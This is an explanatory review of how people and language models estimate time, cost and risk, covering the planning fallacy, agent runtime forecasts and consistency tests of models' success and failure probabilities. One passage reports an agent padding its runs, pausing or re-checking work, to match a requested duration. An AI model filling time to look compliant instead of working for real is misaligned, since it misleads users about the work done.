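# Do AI planning assistants reduce or amplify human optimism in project and risk estimates?

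## How people underestimate time, cost and risk

A project estimate is a forecast of how long a piece of work will take, what it will cost and what could go wrong. These forecasts are often too low. According to *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected in 1957 to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Smaller projects often run late too. Students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected.

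Many people now ask language models for help with estimates. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A student might paste in a thesis outline and ask for a finishing date, and a manager might ask for a budget or a list of risks. The answer could make a hopeful estimate more realistic or even more optimistic. To tell which, we need some idea of how people estimate without help.

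### Four errors that are easy to confuse

The planning fallacy is predicting that one's own task will take less time or money than it does, despite knowing that similar tasks have overrun. Buehler and colleagues give the example of academics who carry home a stuffed briefcase every Friday, intending to finish all the work in it, although they have never got past the first job or two on any previous weekend. Underestimating an unfamiliar kind of work is not the planning fallacy, because the person has no past experience of it to draw on.

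Optimism bias is the broader tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, whether or not a task is involved. In *Time Predictions*, a book-length review of research on estimates of working time, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) give the example that married people underestimate their chance of divorce. They also warn against attributing every low estimate to optimism, since missing knowledge, arithmetic errors or bad luck can produce the same overrun.

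Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to move toward a number people have already seen, even when that number carries no information. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes the best-known demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. Project estimates shift in the same way. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which software professionals estimated the same job after hearing what the customer expected and being told to ignore it. The median estimate was 160 hours when no expectation was mentioned, 300 when the customer expected 800, 100 when the customer expected 40, and 60 when the customer expected an absurd four.

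Overconfidence is being surer than one's accuracy warrants, for example by giving ranges that are too narrow. Flyvbjerg cites a study that asked the finance chiefs of large American companies to give a range they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The true return should have fallen outside their ranges about 20% of the time, but it did so 67% of the time.

These errors can occur separately. A builder who promises a job in twelve weeks, give or take one, and finishes in eight was too pessimistic about the time and overconfident about the margin. Advice that makes a person less optimistic might therefore leave them just as overconfident, or more so. Anchoring can raise estimates as readily as it lowers them, depending on whether the anchor is high or low.

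### The classic experiments

Buehler and colleagues first studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned each student and asked them to predict as accurately as they could when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual date. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by the date they predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

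The students' predictions were too early, but they were still a good guide to the order in which students finished (the correlation between predicted and actual dates was 0.77).

A second study covered everyday jobs such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Participants said how certain they were of finishing on time. For academic work they were 74.1% certain on average, but 37.1% finished on time. Telling half the participants that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that people were only trying to look good. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past events.

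The fourth study tested ways to correct the error. It gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when they finished. Students who received no help with their predictions were 1.3 days too early on average. Those who first recalled their past assignments were still a day too early. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could plausibly happen. Their average error was almost zero because enough of them had become too pessimistic to balance those who stayed too optimistic. Ignoring direction, their typical error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the students who received no help. Anyone judging an AI adviser faces the same problem, because advice can remove a group's average optimism without making individual estimates more accurate.

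### When someone else makes the estimate

The fifth study bears most directly on AI advice. New participants, called observers here, each read the instructions, deadline and predicted completion date of one student from the tutorial study. Some also saw the student's plans, the student's record with similar assignments, or both. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were about four times as likely as the students to mention future problems, and 48% of them referred to the student's past, compared with 2.4% of the students. But they were not more accurate. Their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant in this sample.

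In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) found the same tendency when judges with money at stake estimated how long workers would take to solve a digital jigsaw puzzle. Workers with a five-minute limit took 2.24 minutes on average, while the judges guessed 3.49. With a fifteen-minute limit, workers took 2.75 minutes and the judges guessed 6.89. The longer limit seems to have made the puzzle look like a bigger job to the judges.

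A language model reading someone else's plan is in roughly the same position as these observers, since it has no thesis of its own to finish, but it may not overestimate completion times as they did. Buehler and colleagues did not expect observers always to be pessimistic. Their students happened to finish the tutorial earlier than they said they usually finished such work, so an observer who trusted that record predicted too late a finish. Had the students finished later than usual, the same observer would have predicted too early a finish. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also report a study in which outsiders were more optimistic than insiders. Four-person teams building a Lego model predicted 30 minutes of total work and needed 53. Outside judges, who considered the benefits of cooperation but forgot the effort of coordinating, gave estimates so low that the same teams would have overrun them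 by 140%.

Predictions may also depend on what the observer reads. Observers who saw only a student's plans predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw only the past record predicted 8.8. The difference is small and statistically uncertain, but a chatbot, like the first group, will often see only the planner's own account.

### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who named the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky in 1979, liked to explain it with a project of his own, which Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman had joined a team of academics and teachers developing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. He replied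 that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had made two forecasts. For the first he took the inside view, looking at this team, its resources and its next steps, and imagining how the work would unfold. For the second he took the outside view, estimating from the results of similar past cases rather than the details of the present plan. He already knew those results when he made the first forecast, but he didn't use them because nobody had asked about them.

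Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher who developed it into a practical tool, sets out three steps:

1. Find a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable.
2. Collect what those projects actually cost or how long they took, and lay the results out as a probability distribution.
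3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

In practice, planners move their best guess towards the average of the class and widen their range towards its spread. For the curriculum, this gives a 40% chance of no result and otherwise a duration of seven to ten years. Planners don't have to predict specific problems, because the past results already include the effects of earlier ones. British transport authorities adopted the method in 2004 to raise the cost estimates of large projects.

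Flyvbjerg holds that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to produce a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. This fits the curriculum story better than the tutorial experiment, where linking the past to the present removed the bias but did not improve accuracy. However, the students were relying on memory, and their past assignments turned out to be a poor guide to the new one. A reference class needs real records and precedents. Flyvbjerg concedes that it can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past, and that choosing the class is harder with unfamiliar technology.

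### Honest optimism and deliberate low estimates

Methods for correcting optimism don't help if the planner wants a low estimate. Flyvbjerg treats strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval or money, as a separate cause of overruns. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

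Some forecasts may be too low because planners lie, not because they are optimistic. Flyvbjerg argued in a 2006 paper that honest technical mistakes would be too high about as often as too low and would shrink as methods improved, whereas cost forecasts for transport projects had been too low for 70 years without getting better. This is a good argument against random error, but it does less to separate optimism from deceit, because both make forecasts too low. In a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the related objection that the lack of improvement proves deceit only if experts reliably learn from their own and others' mistakes, which can be doubted. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that both causes operate. Optimism should explain more of the error where stakes and political pressure are low, and misrepresentation more where someone powerful is determined to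 get the project approved.

A third cause of overruns involves neither self-deception nor lying. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people are more likely to start a project when its estimate happens to be low. A couple might repaint their kitchen cabinets if they think it will take a weekend, but not if they think it will take three weeks. Underestimated projects are therefore overrepresented among those that get started and can be measured.

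### Where the planning fallacy is weak or reversed

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general bias towards optimism or pessimism across all the tasks in their review. Estimates for short laboratory tasks tended to be unbiased, and people often overestimated small software jobs. The familiar optimism appeared only when the review was limited to software projects of at least 100 working hours, which have more parts to forget and more ways to go wrong. The median overrun in these projects was about 20%.

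Whether people underestimate time also depends on which time they are estimating. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on how students plan their work, distinguishes how long a task will take from the date it will be finished, and notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally overestimate or underestimate. An essay that takes an hour to write can still be a week late because other things got in the way. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, which collected estimates from nine surgeons over 759 cases. The surgeons underestimated the total time the room was in use by 17.3%, but did not underestimate their own operating time.

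Incentives can also change the size of the error. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reviews earlier experiments and reports that paying people for accurate predictions weakens the fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. In an origami experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, a prize for speed led people to predict shorter times, but their actual times stayed about the same.

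### How to measure an optimistic estimate

Suppose a planner estimates four jobs and says each time that she is 80% sure of finishing within her estimate.

| Job | Estimate (days) | Actual (days) | Estimate ÷ actual | Signed error (days) | Unsigned error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | −10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | +1 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 1.50 | +3 | 3 |
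| Average | 7.5 | 9.5 | 1.00 | −2 | 4 |

A ratio of estimate to actual below 1 means the estimate was too low. Signed error is the estimate minus the actual time, so a negative average suggests optimism. Unsigned error ignores direction and measures how far off she typically was. The three measures can lead to different conclusions. Her average ratio is 1.00, yet the four jobs together overran by eight days, because one large underestimate outweighs two small overestimates. Some researchers divide the actual figure by the estimate instead, so a ratio above 1 means an overrun. Flyvbjerg, for example, reports that dams cost 1.96 times their estimate on average and roads 1.24 times.

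Her certainty needs a separate check. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. She said 80% and finished on time in two cases out of four, or 50%, so she was overconfident. The Brier score puts a number on forecasts like these. For each one, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; then average:

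$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Her two successes contribute 0.04 each and her two failures 0.64 each, for an average of 0.34. A perfect score is zero, and she would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time. The score does not show whether a forecaster is too optimistic or too pessimistic, because both errors can produce equally bad scores.

### The three comparisons

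To tell whether an AI assistant reduces or amplifies optimism, we need to compare three estimates of the same work with what actually happened: the person's estimate alone, the AI's estimate alone, and the person's final estimate after seeing the AI's. The accuracy of the AI's estimate doesn't tell us how accurate the person's final estimate will be. For example, a student might expect to finish a thesis in 34 days when it will take 55. Suppose the AI's estimate is 60 days, which is slightly pessimistic, and the student, not quite believing it, moves to 40. The final estimate is still much too optimistic, but the advice reduced the error. If the AI's estimate were 30 and the student moved to 32, the advice would have amplified the error. We need the student's first estimate to know whether the advice helped.

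## How language models estimate the length of a task

When someone asks a language model how long a task will take, they may want to know the model's own running time or how long a person or team would need, depending on who will do the work. A student planning a thesis or a manager setting a budget needs an estimate of human time. A model's estimates can be too high for one and too low for the other. Running time is much easier to study, because researchers can time a model on hundreds of runs, while few organisations publish how long their staff spent on each task.

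### Forecasts of the model's own running time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The three agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. Some were multiple-choice science questions, while others involved fixing software, editing slides or reproducing a research paper.

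For each task, the researchers asked the agent how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, they gave the agent the same task with no time limit and recorded how long it worked, using a timer it could not access. The separation matters because an agent that has just forecast 20 minutes might adjust its work to match the forecast.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
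| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median running time (minutes) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Slope of forecast on running time | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

Astra's forecasts typically missed by a factor of 2.9, whether too high or too low. On average they were only 1.4 times too high, because roughly a third were too low and partly offset the high ones. Sol's errors were larger and mostly in one direction.

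All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in less than half the time Fable took. The forecasts seem to depend more on the task than on the agent doing it.

The overestimates don't seem to come from agents stopping too soon, since forecasts were also too high in earlier runs by Fable 5 and Sol that scored at least 95%. Stopping early could make a forecast look too high because the timer ran until the agent ended its session, regardless of the quality of its work. An agent that forecast an hour for an hour's work but gave up after five minutes would count as having overestimated.

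Forecasting how long a task needs is a different skill from keeping to a set time, so an agent that finishes on schedule may still be poor at estimating schedules. When the researchers told Astra how long to work, its running time typically differed from the request by a factor of only 1.18, but it sometimes managed this by filling the time. In 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, Astra re-checked earlier work in 74 and paused until the time was up in 14.

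### What the slope measures

An average can hide the fact that forecasts barely change from one task to the next. To check for this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and running times:

$$\log \widehat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

Here $\widehat{T}$ is the forecast, $T$ is the running time, $\alpha$ sets the general level of the forecasts and $\varepsilon$ is the scatter around the line. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly forecasts grow with running time. If the slope is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, while a slope of 0 means every task gets the same forecast.

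Suppose two agents each do three jobs, which take them 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. On a log-log plot of forecast against actual running time, the first agent's forecasts follow a line with slope 1 and the second's follow a line with slope 0.24. Each tenfold increase in running time therefore multiplies the first agent's forecast by 10 and the second's by only $10^{0.24}$, or about 1.74.

| Running time (minutes) | Forecast at slope 1 | Forecast at slope 0.24 |
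|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 100 | 300 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 211 |

The first agent's forecasts are always three times too long, so a user could correct them by dividing by three. The second agent's forecasts are seven times too long for the shortest job, nearly right for the middle one, and almost five times too short for the longest, so no single correction would fix them. Its average error would also depend on the mix of jobs, so the same agent could look pessimistic in one study and optimistic in another.

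In a preliminary study where agents rebuilt existing computer programs from scratch, the slope for an older agent, Claude Opus 4.8, was 0.24. Both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looked like the better forecaster largely because its usual running time was close to that forecast. It worked for 85 minutes on average, and 64% of its forecasts fell within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts came that close.

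The newer agents did much better on the full set of tasks. A tenfold longer running time raises the forecast about eightfold at a slope of 0.89 and about thirteenfold at Astra's slope of 1.12. The 95% intervals for Sol and Astra include 1, and Fable's ends just below it, at 0.99. Sol's error was therefore close to a steady threefold overestimate. These agents showed little sign of switching to underestimates on the longer tasks in the set.

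### Older and smaller models

The errors were larger and more varied in an earlier experiment with much shorter tasks. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate in seconds how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, from a "hello world" program to an essay, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times its actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both models estimated tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds.

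By contrast, two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually gave estimates that were too short, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78. A few very long estimates raised their mean ratios to 1.48 and 2.66, so the models count as optimistic by the median but not by the mean.

OLMo overestimated the time needed for trivial and easy tasks and underestimated it for harder ones. Its estimates were 1.15 times the actual time for trivial tasks, 1.79 for easy, 0.87 for medium, 0.69 for hard and 0.39 for very hard tasks. A simpler explanation than growing optimism is that OLMo's estimates had almost no relation to how long its tasks took. Estimates that don't follow the actual time will be too high for quick tasks and too low for slow ones, much like those of the agent with slope 0.24.

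Models were also uneven at ranking tasks by duration. They were almost always right about which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, because the difference was usually large. Garikaparthi then assembled 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of those 11. The test was hard, since some pairs differed by a tenth of a second, but the result suggests that GPT-5 was judging tasks by how hard they sounded.

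In another test, the same models worked as agents on six jobs, such as building a web page or refactoring old code. GPT-5 completed all six in 75 seconds or less, and its forecasts were between 6 and 26 times too long. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its runs lasted just over ten minutes, three of them longer than it had forecast. Those four running times were within seven seconds of each other, which suggests that the runs hit a time limit. Even so, they may show how a model that usually overestimates could produce an overrun, since its forecast doesn't allow for getting stuck.

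### Why a model cannot time itself

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and this process gives it no information about how many seconds have passed. The same model can also run at very different speeds. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer, though the model receives the same request in all three cases.

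An agent can sometimes work out how much time has passed from other evidence, such as a clock, the dates on files or a program's report of how long it ran. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks and found that the agents mostly read the elapsed time from the record of the session. With that record in view, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit time cues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6.

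Such evidence helps less with a forecast, because the run hasn't happened yet. The model would need to know how long similar runs took, and it normally has no memory of them. People who commit the planning fallacy have this knowledge but fail to use it. A model's misjudgement of its own running time is therefore a different kind of error, even when it resembles the human one.

Models learn a good deal from their training text about how long tasks take people, and this may cause many of their overestimates. In about 4,100 short sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whether the question was about the model itself, another AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. On short tasks, however, the models' estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for a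 person, and other tests with the same two models found the largest overestimates on short tasks. This pattern would make sense if the models started from human working times and adjusted too little for their own speed, but the experiments don't establish that they do.

Agents were no better calibrated when they could read the documentation or try out the program before forecasting, and Sol's forecasts got longer.

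These results matter most to someone handing work over to an agent. For someone who plans to do the work with an AI's help, the total time includes writing the instructions and checking the result as well as the agent's running time.

### Estimates of human working time

The best evidence on how well models estimate the length of human tasks comes from comparing a model's estimates with the time software developers recorded. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), researchers wanted to use the company's Claude models to estimate how long people's tasks would take without AI, so they first tested the models' accuracy on 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. Each ticket briefly described a bug or a requested feature, and came with the developers' own time estimate and the hours they logged.

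Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description and had to give a single number without explanation. The developers knew the code and how long similar tickets had taken, but Claude still ranked the tickets by length nearly as well. The rank correlation between estimated and actual time, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. The gap was wider on a measure that also accounts for how far apart the times are, where Claude scored 0.46 and the developers 0.67. Showing Claude ten example tickets with their actual times made little difference, raising the second score to 0.48 and lowering the rank correlation to 0.39.

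A correlation doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, because doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. Anthropic reports that Claude overestimated short tickets, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. It doesn't give the average size of either error, so we can't tell whether the long tickets took 10% longer than Claude estimated or several times as long.

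Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found similar problems in two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They mainly wanted to estimate how long tasks take people by looking at which tasks AI models complete successfully. For comparison, they also asked the two models directly how long the tasks would take people. Their prompts were fuller than Anthropic's, with the task description, examples covering a range of difficulty, and a request for a written justification. For software tasks, they also asked for separate time estimates for investigation, coding and testing.

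The first set of tasks contained 500 software problems that human annotators had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to more than four hours. Both models gave estimates within a narrow range and did not separate the longer bands well. The second set contained problems from hacking competitions with recorded human times, some over 24 hours. The models put these problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

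The second result arises partly because the competitions recorded first-solve times. These are the fastest team's times, so a realistic estimate for an ordinary expert should be longer. Still, Liu and colleagues' method gave estimates between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the problems they analysed, and the models' direct estimates fell in that range far less often.

Estimating a task's length may be easier for a model after the work is done. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave GPT-5 condensed records of staff sessions with a coding agent and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. On average, GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of those made by METR's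 staff, and they were longer in most of the 34 cases.

The staff figures were also estimates, so if the staff underestimated how long the work would have taken them by hand, GPT-5 may have been closer to the truth. But METR gives several reasons why GPT-5's estimates were probably too long. For example, GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user had quit without objecting, and staff usually work faster than a generic engineer at the tasks they specialise in. GPT-5 also had an easier task than a planner, because it could see what the work had turned out to involve, while a planner has only a description.

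### Why long jobs look underestimated

A statistical effect, rather than optimism about big jobs, partly explains Anthropic's finding that Claude underestimated long tickets. Suppose ten tickets have nearly identical descriptions, but five take one hour and five run into hidden problems and take nine. A sensible estimate for each is five hours, which is correct on average. If we sort the tickets by how long they took, this estimate is four hours too high for every short ticket and four hours too low for every long one.

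Any person or model estimating with limited information will show some of this pattern. The developers had more information about their tickets than Claude did, and their estimates were less bunched together. A planner needs to compare jobs by their estimated length rather than their actual length, because nobody knows in advance which jobs will turn out to be long. If the jobs a model estimates at 40 hours take 40 hours on average, its estimates at that level are not optimistic, even though some of the jobs will overrun badly.

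The bunching can still cause missed deadlines. A manager who receives similar estimates for ten tickets may promise similar delivery dates, and the tickets with hidden problems will be late. A range would show this risk better than a single number.

### Software and construction projects

According to *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025), software developers still rely mainly on expert judgement to estimate effort, and this judgement can be too optimistic. A language model would be useful if it could correct this optimism. To test whether it can, researchers need records of how much effort finished projects took, and these are hard to get.

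A blog post called *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) argues that the public data fall far short of what is needed to train a model to estimate software tasks. Each training example would need a proper description of the task, the code as it stood beforehand, the actual working time and the skills of the people who did it. The same new feature can take an hour in one program and a week in another, and someone who knows the code will probably finish sooner. This argument applies to training a specialised model, so a general one might still give useful estimates. Claude's results on the tickets suggest that a description alone carries some information about how long a task will take. The shortage of records also makes any model's estimates hard to check.

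Some studies use a substitute for working time. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on story points, the scores software teams give tasks for their relative size. Each team has its own scale, so five points might mean a day's work in one project and a week's in another. A model can reproduce a team's points well without predicting whether the project will be late. If the team regularly gives too few points to a certain kind of work, a model that reproduces its scores will repeat the mistake.

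The same difficulty arises in construction. *CONSTRUCTA* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to fill in missing parts of building schedules, including start and finish dates. Its evaluation measures how well the schedules fit expert workflows and practical limits such as the availability of resources. This is a reasonable test of whether a schedule makes sense, but only a comparison with actual finishing dates would show whether it is optimistic. *CEQuest* (2025), a set of questions on reading construction drawings and making estimates, notes that the field has lacked public benchmarks for such work. A model that reads a drawing correctly may produce a better list of quantities, but the drawing doesn't show what delays or price rises to expect.

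### From minutes to months

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, nearly a thousand times the typical running time in *AgentTime*. The single-step tasks in Garikaparthi's experiment lasted at most about 90 seconds. Most of the human tasks in the other tests were longer, but each was a single ticket or problem, not a whole project.

The fitted lines in *AgentTime* do not establish whether agents would underestimate or overestimate much longer tasks. If each line passes through the agent's average ratio at its median running time, then for a job that would take the agent 160 hours, Fable's line gives a forecast about 40% too short and Astra's gives one about three times too long. Small differences in slope hardly matter over a few minutes but lead to opposite conclusions over a month of work. Neither figure is a prediction, because nothing in the data shows that the lines stay straight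 that far out.

Human projects also involve delays that these tests leave out. The agents received complete instructions and could start at once. A team renovating an office has to wait for permits and deliveries, and the client may change the plan halfway through, so even a perfect estimate of the working hours would not predict the finishing date.

Models can produce long estimates. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 how long it would take to recreate LuaJIT, a widely used piece of programming software, it estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two years of full-time work) for a skilled human. But a long estimate isn't necessarily cautious, and there is no recorded time for a person doing that exact job to compare it with.

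Research on people gives another reason not to expect models to be as cautious about large projects. People tend to overestimate small jobs and underestimate large ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found them optimistic about 100-hour software projects, and most tests of models involve far shorter work. The models' overestimates could therefore reflect either general caution or the pattern seen in people.

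## Whether models expect good outcomes too often

A project can finish on schedule and still fail. Someone who asks a language model about risks wants to know how likely the product is to sell or the permit to be approved, and a model that overestimates these chances will make a weak plan look safe. This error is harder to measure than an error in a duration estimate. If a model gives a new shop a 70% chance of making a profit and the shop closes, the forecast may still have been sound, because it allowed for a 30% chance of failure.

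Researchers have used two methods to study whether models expect good outcomes too often. Some check whether a model's answers contradict each other, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Others compare the average probability across many forecasts with how often the events happened.

### An early survey of biases

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including optimism and the planning fallacy. Each test presented two versions of a management problem and scored the difference between the answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero meant no bias.

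In the optimism test, a model estimated separately how likely a situation was to happen to itself and to somebody else. It counted as optimistic if it expected better luck for itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.14, a slight bias. This score is weak evidence of how the model would rate a user's project, because the user is the "somebody else" in this comparison.

In the planning-fallacy test, a model decided how much time to allocate to a project, first with no background and then after reading how far similar projects had overrun. The model was counted as showing the fallacy if it changed its answer too little. GPT-4o's score was small and apparently negative, at about −0.16, which would be consistent with it allowing more time after reading about the overruns. It is impossible to tell whether it allowed enough time, because the projects were invented and had no completion times.

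### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for contradictions in models' probabilities. One of their scenarios describes a neighbourhood clothing store that is thinking of selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked for one. The model estimates the probability that the online channel becomes profitable and, separately, the probability that it does not. One of the two must happen, so the answers should add up to 100%. The score, called Skew, measures how far they depart from this:

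$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr)$$

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the model's failure estimate implies. Cho and Koshiyama count the model as optimistic if its direct estimate of success is higher than the implied one, which makes Skew positive, and as pessimistic if it is lower.

Their opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is 70 − (100 − 15), or −15, which makes it pessimistic. Many readers would call it optimistic instead, because its estimate of failure seems too low. Either reading could be right, because the two estimates should add up to 100% and they don't show which one is wrong. If the true chance of success is 85%, the success estimate is too low, but if it is 70%, the failure estimate is too low.

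The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

A positive Skew just means that the two answers add up to more than 100%, and swapping them leaves the score unchanged. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%:

| The model's error | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success too high, failure too low | 80 | 20 | 0 |
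| Both too high | 60 | 60 | +20 |
| Only failure too high | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Both too low | 40 | 40 | −20 |

The first model has optimism bias as psychologists define it, but its Skew is zero. The third model overestimates the risk of failure, yet its Skew classifies it as optimistic. Skew is therefore a poor test of optimism, though it is a good test of consistency.

### What sixteen models answered

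Cho and Koshiyama gave 60 scenarios to 16 models from eight companies, all older than the agents in *AgentTime*. The scenarios covered study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. Each was vague enough that a reasonable estimate could lie anywhere between 20% and 80%. Each model answered every question several times. The researchers left out answers of exactly 50%, which some models gave often, but including them would have changed each model's Skew by at most 1.3 points.

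Fourteen models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's small GLM-4.7-flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 overall and +13.7 on work projects, its highest score for any of the six subjects. Only Anthropic's larger models, Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative scores, while its smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Scores varied much more between models than between languages.

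On 15 control questions that stated the probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants, every model gave the stated figure. The contradictions appeared only when a model had to estimate the probability itself.

For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama also report how far the average success and failure estimates lay from 50%, based on a smaller set of runs. The averages work out as follows:

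| Model | Average chance of success (%) | Average chance of failure (%) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Four of the six models rated failure as more likely than success on average. Gemini Pro 3.1 put the chance of success at 48% and of failure at 56%, yet it still counts as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both probabilities, but they still describe fourteen of the sixteen models as optimistic. Their results support only the narrower claim that most of the models overrate at least one of the two outcomes. Because the scenarios are invented, we can't tell which one.

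This could still mislead a planner. If a model tends to overrate whatever outcome the question mentions, its answer will be too hopeful when someone asks how likely a plan is to work and too gloomy when they ask how likely it is to fail. People who are keen on a plan probably ask the first question more often.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Some companies publish both versions, so Cho and Koshiyama could test eleven models on the same scenarios before and after post-training.

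The effect depended on the model family. Skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The largest change was in Google's Gemma-2-2b, where skew went from −17.5 to +36.0. Skew fell by 2.8 points in Mistral-Small-24B, but only about a tenth of the base model's answers were usable.

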